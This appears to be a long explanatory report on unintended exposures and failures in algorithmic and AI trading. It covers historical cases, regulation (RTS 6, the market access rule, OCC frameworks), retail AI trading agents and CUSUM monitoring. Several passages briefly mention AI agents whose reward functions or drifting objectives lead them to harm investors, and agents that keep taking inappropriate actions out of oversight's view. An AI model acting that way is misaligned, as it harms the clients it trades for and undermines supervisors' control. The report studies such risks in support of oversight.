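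The other weakness is the single test year. After allowing for the number of strategies tried, Jiang and colleagues report a probability between 39% and 85% that the performance is genuine, below the usual standard of 95%. They also estimate that with more than about $30 million in S&P 500 shares, the strategy's own trades would erode the profit.

An apparent alpha can also come from a backtest that uses news before it was published, and no factor regression would reveal this. With 2026 data, a simple rule that traded on earnings headlines gained 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched news to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when it used the minute of publication. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. Alpha-R1 seems sound in this respect. It uses only news from at least 30 minutes before the market opens, and it reports a check of 2,690 input files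 that found no later information.

### A live account with a tilt to illiquid shares

In *OOM-RL*, Liu and Chen (2026) traded their own money in Chinese shares from July 2024 to February 2026. Language models wrote and revised the trading software. When the account lost money, Liu and Chen discussed the losses with the models and directed the changes. The paper names Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and the Claude 4.6 series. Although "RL" usually stands for reinforcement learning, nobody updated the models' weights.

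| Period | Trading days | Market beta | Alpha, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2024 | 73 | 0.74 | −25.1% |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 235 | 0.61 | 1.4% |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 94 | 0.83 | 30.1% |
| Whole study | 402 | 0.70 | 2.8% |

The alpha of 30.1% has a t-statistic of 1.69, which implies a standard error of nearly 18 percentage points. It also comes from the best of three periods, and the researchers changed the system between them. If the remainder was about equally volatile throughout, the alpha of 2.8% for the whole study has a t-statistic of about 0.3. Liu and Chen say the later result is inconclusive and isn't evidence of lasting skill. They also report that a simple mix of cash, an index fund, bonds and gold returned 39.8% over the study, compared with 30.1% for the trading account.

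They attribute the poor start mainly to trading costs, which averaged 0.08% each way. At the simulated turnover of 67 times capital a year, these costs would total 5% to 11% a year, depending on whether turnover counts both purchases and sales. The shortfall was 25%, so most of it must have had another cause, such as bad picks or a factor bet.

For the final period, Liu and Chen also adjusted for liquidity, momentum and volatility, which left the alpha almost unchanged at 29.8%. The regression did show a large tilt towards shares that are hard to trade, with an exposure of −0.52 to the liquidity factor. Such shares usually belong to smaller companies, and Liu and Chen didn't adjust for size, so some of the remaining alpha could come from a bet on smaller companies.

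The three style factors together cost the account only an annualised 0.3% or so, so a reviewer who looked at profits alone would see no problem. But illiquid shares can fall sharply in price when many owners need to sell at once, and five months without such an episode provide little evidence about that risk. Liu and Chen could assess it better by running a stress scenario based on a past sell-off and estimating how many days it would take to sell the account's holdings.

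## Failures in deployed trading systems

Firms seldom explain in public how their trading systems went wrong. Most of what is known comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes its findings when it penalises a firm, and from researchers who reconstruct events from market data. The four cases here involve firms trading their clients' money or their own, and the problems took from 45 minutes to more than four years to stop.

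### August 2007: funds that lost money together

In August 2007, many quantitative equity funds were running roughly the strategy that the designers of our $100 million agent wanted. They held long positions in hundreds of stocks and short positions in hundreds of others, had almost no market beta, and expected to profit from many small, unrelated bets. In the week of 6 August, some of the most successful of these funds lost more in three days than their risk models had allowed for. Press reports put their losses for the month to that point at 5% to 30%.

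No outsider had the funds' positions. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general type on 3,724 American shares:

> position in share i = −(return of share i yesterday − average return yesterday) ÷ N

N is the number of stocks. If the average stock rose 1% yesterday, the strategy takes a long position in a stock that fell 1% and a short position of the same size in a stock that rose 3%. The positions sum to zero, and the strategy makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse.

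Khandani and Lo's strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day before trading costs in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006, as competition for the same profits grew. Funds could make up the difference by borrowing. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as longs plus shorts, divided by capital, which makes our agent's leverage 2 to 1. Their strategy needed leverage of almost 8 to 1 to earn as much in 2006 as in 1998. For our agent, that would mean holding the same $200 million of positions with $25 million of capital.

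| August 2007 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | 0.50% | 2.01% | 2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | 0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | 1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | 5.92% | 23.67% | 0.04% |

From Tuesday to Thursday the strategy lost 6.85% at the lower leverage, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility. At 8 to 1 it lost over a quarter of its capital. Funds that still held their positions recovered most of the loss on Friday. Adding up the daily returns, a fund that kept its positions at 8 to 1 lost 1.7% over the week, while one that halved them before Thursday lost 7.8%.

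Khandani and Lo propose that at least one large fund quickly sold off a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. For days, its trades pushed prices against funds with similar positions, which then sold too.

The pattern of losses fits this account fairly well. The market rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in share prices can't explain the losses on those days. When Khandani and Lo ran the strategy separately on ten groups of companies sorted by size, it lost 9.3% in three days on the fourth-smallest group and 3.5% on the largest companies, but gained 2.5% on the smallest. Large funds had the most reason to trade the middle groups, because the biggest companies offered little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade. Friday's rebound also suggests temporary selling pressure, since bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for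 longer.

The same strategy had no such losses in August 1998, when Russia's default led to the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Khandani and Lo suggest that by 2007 there was more money in these strategies, more leverage, and more firms that traded both shares and credit, so trouble in one market could force sales in the other.

### The exposure that no fund could see in its own book

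The funds were exposed to one another's decisions to sell. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with an imaginary strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and shorts those with even ones. There is no economic reason for these shares to move together, and a factor risk model would classify the portfolio's risk as specific to individual shares. But if several large funds adopt the strategy and one of them liquidates its portfolio, all of them lose money.

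The square-root law gives a rough estimate of such a loss. Suppose our agent has no momentum exposure and its risk model forecasts a specific volatility of 3% a year, or 0.19% a day. Other funds with the same positions then close them, trading 10% of a day's volume in each share. If each share has a daily volatility of 1.75% and the law's constant is one, each price moves 0.55% against the agent. The agent loses 0.55% on its longs and another 0.55% on its shorts. The total loss is $1.1 million, about six times the forecast daily standard deviation.

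Crowding can make a strategy look safer. Traders who buy falling shares and sell rising ones dampen price moves, so measured volatility falls as more of them join. Khandani and Lo point out that funds then use the lower volatility to justify more leverage. Many managers also end up with similar bets because they use the same few commercial risk models and the same historical data.

Data from the whole market could have shown some of this. In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) ranked the shares in the S&P 1500 index from 1 to 10 on each of five factors: three measures of value, price momentum and growth in earnings. They then ran a regression across shares each day:

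> turnover of share i = c + Σ_f d_f × |rank of share i on factor f − 5.5| + remainder

Turnover is the number of shares traded divided by the number in existence. The absolute-value term is largest for shares ranked 1 or 10, which factor funds hold short or long. If those funds are trading unusually heavily, the regression explains more of the variation in turnover. From January to June 2007, it explained at most 5% of the variation. That proportion climbed from late July and exceeded 10% in early August.

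A fund that ran this regression every evening might have had about a week of warning, but the warning would have been ambiguous. The formula ignores whether a trade is a purchase or a sale, so funds building positions would produce the same signal as funds closing them. Nobody knew in advance that 5% was unusual, either.

Khandani and Lo found signs of two bursts of selling in five-minute price data. One lasted from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and the other from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. Their simulated strategy made money on both days, so its daily returns showed no sign of trouble.

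Another possible warning is a rise in the correlation between successive returns, a sign of illiquid holdings. Khandani and Lo (2007) tracked this correlation for a natural gas trade that the hedge fund Amaranth reportedly held in large size. The 90-day correlation crossed its 95% confidence limit on 18 April 2006, and the fund failed that September. Khandani and Lo chose this example knowing that the fund had failed, so it doesn't show how often the measure gives false alarms. For long-short share funds as a group, the average correlation had been rising since 2000, which pointed to a growing problem but not to any particular week.

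The researchers stress that all their evidence is indirect. They can't tell whether the first seller was forced to sell or chose to, and their strategy is much simpler than a real fund's. In 2007 they assumed that industry insiders knew what had happened, but a year later they thought even insiders may not have been aware of the wider context.

Goldman Sachs traced about half of the funds' joint losses on 19 August 2026 to momentum. A fund could have found its momentum exposure in its own holdings the evening before. The other half of the losses may have come partly from positions that the funds shared for reasons no standard factor covers.

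### Learning agents that all run for the exit

Funds in 2007 resembled one another because people had built them from the same research. Learning agents might converge even without shared design decisions about what to hold. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated mutual fund in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank bulletin. Several agents own shares in the fund, and each decides whether to redeem them (take its money out). If too many redeem, the fund fails and those who stayed may get nothing.

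Some of the agents used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate of what each action pays and adjusts it after each try:

> new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate)

These agents all redeemed, even when the fund's investments were strong enough to survive if everyone left. The cause is known as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.5 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. Staying is better on average, at 1.35. But with a learning rate of 0.3, a single failure cuts an accurate estimate from 1.35 to 0.95. The agent now prefers to redeem, and since it has stopped staying, it rarely gets the experience that would correct the estimate. (These payoffs are illustrative.)

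The other agents were language models, which did not learn from repeated payoffs. They never redeemed when the fund was strong. In an intermediate range, where it made sense to stay if the others stayed and leave if the others left, identical models with identical instructions made different decisions. Giving each model its own imprecise information about the fund made their decisions more alike.

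The experiment shows that similar learning can lead agents to sell at the same time without communicating. A report on holdings wouldn't reveal this beforehand, since it would show only that each agent owns shares in a fund. But the experiment involves one yes-or-no decision, with no share trading or market prices, so it doesn't measure how likely trading agents are to sell together or how much they would lose. A firm could learn something more specific by running several copies of its own agent in one simulated market, although it can't do the same with its competitors' agents.

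### AXA Rosenberg: two sets of units

AXA Rosenberg chose shares for its clients largely by computer. One model forecast returns, a risk model measured specific and factor risks, and an optimiser balanced the returns against the risks. In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code connecting it to the optimiser. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), some parts of the risk model sent numbers as decimals and others as percentages. The code was supposed to convert the decimals but didn't, so the optimiser gave far too little weight to factor risks.

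People usually describe this as an error in the risk model, but the faulty code was in the optimiser. The effect is easy to reproduce for our agent, if we suppose that factor volatilities arrive as decimals and specific volatilities as percentages. The momentum bet's 4.4% arrives as 0.044, and the optimiser treats it as 0.044%:

| | With conversion | Without conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility from momentum | 4.4% | 0.044% |
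| Volatility from specific returns | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Total volatility | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Momentum's share of variance | 68% | 0.02% |

With the figures on the right, reducing the momentum exposure barely improves the optimiser's objective. AXA Rosenberg's clients had larger industry and other factor bets than the firm had intended.

The firm could have found the unintended exposures by examining the portfolios' holdings, and clients did complain that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries. Since the fault lay in the connection between the risk model and the optimiser, running the risk model directly on the finished portfolios would probably have given the right exposures. A simple test before launch might also have caught the error. Multiplying every factor volatility by ten should make a working optimiser change the portfolio substantially, but this one would hardly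 have changed it. The firm ran simulations before the launch, but they did not reveal the error, and nobody independently checked the two programmers' code.

An employee found the error in June 2009, after 26 months, when he compared the existing risk model with its planned replacement. He wanted to fix it immediately. The SEC's account of what happened next is the most useful part of the order because it shows how much time can pass between discovery, correction and disclosure.

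| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The error enters live trading |
| Late June 2009 | The employee reports it to senior colleagues |
| September 2009 | The firm corrects American portfolios |
| October to November 2009 | It corrects the other portfolios |
| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the group's chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells SEC staff, who have arrived for an examination |
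| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

A senior official had told the employees to keep quiet. The SEC (2011) later identified him as Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, when it charged him with fraud. He settled for $2.5 million and a lifetime ban from the securities industry, according to Courthouse News' *SEC Whacks Quant*. Some members of the committee that approved the correction didn't know they were correcting an error.

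Meanwhile, a team in London was investigating the clients' complaints. By August 2009 it was close to finding the error on its own, and in early September colleagues admitted the error. This is some evidence that separate reviewers can find a fault that the people responsible for a model are hiding, although this team took most of a year.

The firm's returns were much less helpful. In July 2009 the firm told a client that market volatility had caused the poor results. That explanation was easy to believe after a financial crisis, and nobody could have refuted it from a few months of disappointing returns.

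The error cost 608 of AXA Rosenberg's 1,421 client portfolios about $217 million. The company repaid that sum and also paid a $25 million penalty. A consulting firm had calculated the loss by estimating each portfolio's extra factor exposure every month and applying the return on those factors. If the factors had gained during those months, the same error would have made the clients money.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

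Knight Capital, a broker, used a routing program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. SMARS was supposed to stop when the customer's order was complete. According to the SEC's order, on 1 August 2012 SMARS received 212 small orders from retail customers and sent out millions of orders over 45 minutes. These led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares, and left Knight with large positions that it had not meant to take.

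According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers, and no one checked. The old code on that server had once counted completed trades and stopped the orders when the total was reached, but Knight had moved this feature to another part of the program and never retested the old code. The orders that triggered the old code were eligible for a new programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*.

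The fills would have exposed the fault almost at once. A supervisor needs only one comparison, which a computer can make after every trade:

> shares traded for a customer's order ≤ shares the customer ordered

Knight traded an average of about 147,000 shares a second. Even if the 212 orders had averaged 10,000 shares each, which is unlikely for small retail orders, they would have totaled 2.1 million shares. The router would have passed that total in about 14 seconds at this rate.

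Knight had a system that monitored its positions, but it depended on people reading it. According to *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), the firm also ignored dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began. These messages were more useful than any record of positions, because acting on them could have prevented the first bad trade.

Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router malfunctioned. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and merged with another trading firm, Getco, the following year.

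Daily holdings and factor regressions are too slow to catch failures this fast. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), by staff from financial supervisors in ten countries and the European Union, warns that a firm can build up a large unintended position before its end-of-day risk checks take effect. If a fault made our agent buy $50 million of shares by mid-morning, its momentum report would be accurate but would not arrive until that evening. An automatic limit on the day's trading would stop the buying, if the limit ran outside the agent's own code. At Knight, the feature that should have stopped the orders was part of the program that failed.

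### Two Sigma: the settings behind the model

Two Sigma manages more than $60 billion with computer models. It kept the code of its live models in a secure file that only its engineers could update, according to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*. But it stored some of the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, in a database that other staff could edit without approval.

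Between 2021 and 2023, one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes to these parameters, causing 14 live models to trade differently from how the firm intended. Carlton Fields' *Builder of Investment Models Deviates From Blueprint*, a law firm's summary of the SEC's findings, reports about $165 million of losses for some clients and more than $400 million of unintended gains for others.

Two Sigma's clients were therefore at least $235 million better off overall, so an alarm based on the firm's total profit would not have gone off. The changes were still harmful, because the clients who lost money got no share of the gains, and the clients who gained had also taken risks that the firm hadn't approved.

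Comparing a record of every database change with a list of approved changes would have detected this. A firm can also run the approved version on each day's data and compare its trades with the live ones. Suppose the approved settings would give our agent a momentum exposure of 0.10, but after an unauthorised change its live portfolio has 0.30. That is within the limit of 0.37, so the exposure report raises no alarm, but the two lists of trades differ on the first day. The comparison works best for programs that always make the same decision from the same data. With a language model, a reviewer would need repeated runs to tell a changed setting from ordinary randomness.

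Employees had noticed the weakness by March 2019, before the changes, and had warned senior managers. Two Sigma didn't address it until August 2023, according to the SEC. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, which also settled a charge that it had broken a rule protecting whistleblowers. Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025) reports that the firm neither admitted nor denied the SEC's claims when it settled in January 2025. The settlement doesn't resolve a related criminal case.

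### The failures nobody reports

Cases like these are good evidence of how failures happen. An SEC order can establish that a missing unit conversion disabled a control at one firm, which gives other firms reason to test for the same fault. The orders are settlements, so no court has tested their findings, but their dates and sums are specific enough to be useful. The account of August 2007 is weaker evidence because it relies on simulated portfolios.

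The known cases don't show how often trading systems fail, because neither the total number of failures nor the number of systems in use is public. Three known cases would imply about nine serious failures in total if firms discover and disclose one in three, but about 300 if they discover and disclose one in a hundred.

The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose half of all unintended exposures lose money and half make money, and people discover 40% of the losing ones but only 10% of the profitable ones. Then 80% of the known cases would be losses, and a reader would conclude that unintended exposures usually lose money.

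Firms also do not disclose every failure. AXA Rosenberg told the SEC about its error only after learning that an examination was coming, though it had already started an internal investigation and might have disclosed the error anyway. The Senior Supervisors Group urges firms to record near-misses even when they lose no money. A fault corrected before it loses money gives the same information about the mechanism as one that costs $460 million, but outsiders will probably never hear of it.

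## What rules require and what supervisors have found

Rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain specify in detail how trading firms must limit their orders and credit, but leave factor exposure largely to the firms. Our $100 million agent could comply with the rules while most of its risk came from momentum.

### Limits on orders and credit

The main American rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC accused Knight Capital of breaking. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders that are probably mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate another order.

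The broker can hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it has to keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits. An agent that trades through a broker therefore can't raise its own credit limit, and a fault in the agent's code shouldn't disable that limit.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied to investment firms since January 2018. It covers more of an algorithm's life cycle than the American rule.

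| When | US market access rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before an algorithm goes live | Nothing specific | Tests away from live trading; limits on orders, positions, instruments and venues |
| Before each order | Credit or capital threshold; checks on price, size and duplicates | Limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages |
| During trading | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Alerts within five seconds; continuous checks on market and credit risk |
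| Every year | Review of the controls; certificate from the chief executive | Self-assessment, stress tests and a validation report |

Britain kept RTS 6, a European Commission regulation, after leaving the EU. The official British copy carries a warning that national regulators may have amended it, so some details may now differ from the EU version.

RTS 6 is most precise about speed and volume. An alert within its five-second limit would have reached Knight's staff after the firm had traded about 735,000 shares, at its average rate, instead of the 397 million it eventually traded. The yearly stress tests must include twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These two tests show whether the firm's computers can handle the load, but a firm can pass them without calculating what its agent would lose if momentum fell.

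The American certificate has a similar gap. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the industry body that regulates brokers, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the certificate. A chief executive who signs it confirms that the broker's controls comply with the rule, but this is little evidence of what bets customers' agents hold.

### Factor exposure

Neither text mentions factor exposure, though some provisions could cover it. The American rule suggests setting thresholds by sector or security "where appropriate". RTS 6 requires limits on strategy positions and continuous monitoring of market risk "in terms of effective exposure". It also requires firms to consider in their yearly self-assessment whether their strategies are directional. A firm could set a momentum limit under any of these provisions, but it could also comply without one.

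Suppose our agent starts with no momentum exposure. Its limits are $2 million per order, $210 million of positions in total, and $5 million net long or short. Each day it replaces two longs with recent winners and two shorts with recent losers, at $1 million each. After 50 trading days it has replaced all 200 positions, and its momentum exposure is 1.1. No order exceeds $1 million, and the total and net positions barely change, so the agent never reaches a limit.

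A limit on the agent's market risk could have revealed this. The agent's forecast volatility has risen from 3.0% to 5.3%, or from $3 million to $5.3 million a year, which would have breached a 4% limit. But the monitoring RTS 6 requires covers the whole firm's market risk. If the firm's other trading has an independent volatility of $20 million a year, the momentum bet raises the firm's total from $20.2 million to $20.7 million, a change so small that few people would investigate it.

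A clause in the testing rules comes closer to covering unintended exposures. It requires the firm's methods to ensure, before an algorithm goes live, that it "does not behave in an unintended manner". An accidental momentum bet seems to count as unintended, provided the firm has written down that it doesn't want one. But the clause applies only to algorithms whose decisions lead to automated execution. If a language model picks shares and a person trades them by hand, the picks can carry the same exposure to momentum without the model having to go through these tests.

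RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which immediately cancels unexecuted orders but doesn't close positions. If a supervisor used it to stop our agent on day 50, the portfolio would still lose $1.1 million for each 1% fall in the momentum factor, and someone would have to decide how quickly to sell. The firm's continuity plan must include arrangements for managing such positions.

RTS 6 requires firms to keep much of the evidence a reviewer needs. Firms must be able to trace each order to the algorithm responsible. High-frequency firms must keep order records for five years, including the time of each decision to trade and the person or algorithm that made it. A reviewer could combine these records with market prices to calculate implementation shortfall or rebuild positions through the day, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to do so.

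### When retraining counts as a change

Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise each "substantial update" to an algorithm. The firm must also record who made and who approved any material change to its trading software. Such a record could have exposed the unapproved changes at Two Sigma if the firm had counted its parameters as part of the software.

The regulation doesn't define "substantial" or "material", so firms with learning agents have to decide which retrainings count. Our agent's monthly refits raised its standardised momentum exposure from 0.19 to 0.30 to 0.45. If the firm treats a change in exposure of at least 0.20 as material, neither refit qualifies when compared with the version before it. If the firm instead compares each version with the last reviewed version, the second refit qualifies because exposure has moved by 0.26 in total.

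The yearly validation may not catch this drift, because an agent that a firm refits every month goes through twelve versions between validations.

### American bank guidance in late 2026

In April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, describes principles for developing, validating and monitoring models. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. Compliance is voluntary, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance.

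In November the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a separate framework for generative and agentic AI. It is a guide for examiners that creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it (National Law Review, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), lists market activities among the uses the framework covers. Examiners may look at what a bank has authorised a system to do, whether its scope has drifted, and whether human reviewers have the time, information and authority to stop it. The framework also warns of systems that keep running while taking inappropriate actions. An agent with an unintended exposure fits that description because it doesn't crash and its orders look normal.

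The bank's use of the agent determines which of the two documents applies. A neural network that suggests hedges to a trader probably falls under the April guidance, while a language model that trades by itself falls under the November framework. The neural network may count as agentic if the bank lets it place its own orders, even though the network's policy hasn't changed. In either case, the bank could include tolerance bands for momentum and other factors in its description of the agent's permitted use. An examiner could then compare the holdings with those bands.

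By October, American regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The questions centred on uses such as cybersecurity.

### Ten British trading firms

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, checked how well ten firms complied with RTS 6. All ten were principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested more data and met the firms.

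All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, and most had a complete inventory of their algorithms. Testing was more uneven. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions, and firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations. Some firms hadn't clearly documented what counted as a material change. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithms to challenge the traders effectively.

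Many inventories described each algorithm's intended behaviour, and some also listed its risk limits. These descriptions could be the starting point for detecting unintended exposures, but the Weyerhaeuser dispute showed that a description such as "market neutral" also needs to be quantified.

The FCA reports most of its findings as true of "some" or "many" firms, so a reader can't tell whether a weakness affected two firms or five. Ten firms are also a small sample. If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen firms and finds no failures, the failure rate among all firms could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

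> 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The FCA found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Even if it chose the ten at random, this result is compatible with about 26% of similar firms lacking them. The result also can't be extended to hedge funds or asset managers, which run different strategies and weren't in the sample.

Self-assessments are good evidence that a firm has written a policy, named someone responsible or recorded a test, but weaker evidence that its controls work. At AXA Rosenberg, some employees knew about the error and kept quiet, so a validation report based on their answers would probably have missed it. The FCA thought the quality of self-assessments had improved since its 2018 review, but that could mean either that the firms have better controls or just that they write better assessments. A supervisor could test the controls by asking a firm to put a known momentum bet in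 a test account without telling the monitoring staff, then timing how long they take to report it.

Some firms already do something similar with market abuse alerts by re-examining a random sample of those that staff have closed. By the same formula, finding no mistakes in a sample of 60 would put the error rate below about 5%. This is useful evidence of how well staff handle alerts, but it can't reveal abuse that never triggered an alert.

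The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had required attestations from two firms. An attestation is another form of self-report, in which a firm formally confirms that it has taken, or will take, certain steps. The FCA had made no further data requests by September 2025, though it had published the review only weeks earlier.

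### Do trading agents need rules of their own?

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for what it called a "wait-and-see approach" to AI (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). The Bank disagreed, citing scenario analysis and simulations, including tests of whether AI agents herd by making the same trades at the same time (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

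The Bank's deputy governor went further in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She warned that agents that respond alike to the same events could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from the original goals. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to oversee every action, and questioned whether rules that apply equally to all technologies would remain sufficient. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that such rules were sufficient.

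Breeden didn't announce any new rules. The Bank is running experiments with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features cause agents to herd. She said this work could also explore whether to build public policy goals into agents' objectives, and whether authorities need market-wide stops that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

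A market-wide trading halt could help in a sudden crash, but it might do little in an episode like August 2007. The market rose on two of the three days when quantitative funds were losing heavily, so a halt triggered by a falling index would not have taken effect on those days. To recognise the problem, authorities would need to see that many funds were closing similar positions.

Breeden's concern about drifting objectives covers only some unintended exposures. An agent's exposure can drift while its objective stays the same, so firms still have to measure its positions.

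Reuters reported that by October the Bank and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, which deal with disruption after it happens.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping the existing rules. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. A credit limit blocks an oversized order whether it comes from a language model or a fixed formula, and RTS 6's ban on unintended behaviour covers both. Rules written for one technology can also become outdated, and firms can argue that their systems don't meet the definition.

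Existing rules seem well suited to runaway order programs but less suited to herding, because every firm can stay within its own limits while all of them sell the same shares. Firms don't have to measure factor exposure for their algorithms, with or without AI, so an AI rule would help with unintended exposures only if it made firms state which exposures they want and measure the ones they have.

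### Retail accounts that accept agents

In 2026 Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents for private investors. Finder, a comparison website, reviewed their public disclosures and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Service | What the customer is responsible for | Monitoring and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from the agent's trades; Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agent | Separate account; notification of each trade; support staff can compare instructions with trades |
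| Public | Deciding whether a strategy is suitable and checking the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | The final decision on every trade | Customer sets the rules and can test them on past data |
| Coinbase for Agents | All trading activity | Separate sub-account; limits on capital, trade size and permitted assets |
| Webull | Checking orders and monitoring positions | Connects to the main account; disclosures describe no separate one |

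None of the safeguards Finder compares measures factor exposure. Robinhood's comparison of instructions with trades can show that an agent disobeyed, but many unintended bets are consistent with the instructions. If a customer asks for "good companies" and the agent buys ten recent winners, each notification shows an ordinary purchase. SoFi's approach is more promising in principle, because a customer who fixes the rules in advance can check which stocks those rules would have selected in the past and look for a factor tilt before risking any money.

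The terms don't remove all of a broker's duties. A broker that gives customers access to an exchange must still check their orders against credit and size limits, and the market access rule doesn't make this depend on whether a person or a program chose the trade. Responsibility for the decision is less clear. In June the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker's obligations still apply when another company's AI places the trade. No public reply had been reported when Finder published its comparison.

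Finder also cites a 2026 report in which FINRA warned that poorly designed reward functions could lead agents to make decisions that harm investors. FINRA expects brokers to have a framework for supervising such tools. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails but doesn't cover customers' investment losses.

Customers can see their own holdings, however, so they can roughly check for a momentum bet without a risk model. They can compare each share's return over the past year with the rest of the market. Of ten shares picked at random, about three would be in the market's top 30%. If nine of a customer's ten holdings are, the agent is probably betting on momentum.

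## Why monitoring past behaviour falls short for systems that learn

Retrospective monitoring, such as yearly validations, regressions on returns and reviews of fills, evaluates an agent from records of its past behaviour. This works reasonably well for a program that never changes, but a learning agent changes whenever its designers retrain it, or continuously if it learns while it trades. The policy that makes its next trades may therefore have produced little or none of the record.

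### How long a change takes to show

The standard tool for detecting a change in performance is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. In 2003 Thomas Philips, David Stein and Emmanuel Yashchin of IBM Research adapted it to fund managers. The test keeps a running score, which changes every month:

> new score = max(0, old score + k − z)

Here z is the month's return minus the benchmark's, divided by the usual volatility of that difference, and k is halfway between the average z of a good manager and that of a bad one. Bad months raise the score, good months lower it, and a score above a set threshold triggers an alarm. The score can't fall below zero because a negative sum would only reflect old evidence that all was well (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*).

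A common measure of a manager's skill is the information ratio, which is the average return relative to the benchmark divided by the volatility of that relative return. If our $100 million agent's choice of companies beats the benchmark by 1.5% a year with a volatility of 3%, its information ratio is 0.5. The monthly ratio is 0.144, so if "bad" means no skill at all, k is 0.072. Losing all its skill would raise the score by only 0.072 in an average month, while luck typically moves it by about 1.

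Uthaisaad's *cusumActMgr*, a manual for software that runs the test, sets the threshold at 6.66. At that threshold, a manager who stays good triggers a false alarm every 84 months on average, and one whose information ratio drops from 0.5 to zero triggers a true alarm after 41 months.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but slows detection. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives 5 standard deviations as a typical level in manufacturing. For our agent, a standard approximation suggests that a threshold of 5 would cut the detection time to about two and a half years, with a false alarm about every four years. A threshold of 10 would produce a false alarm about every 19 years, but detection would take six and a half years.

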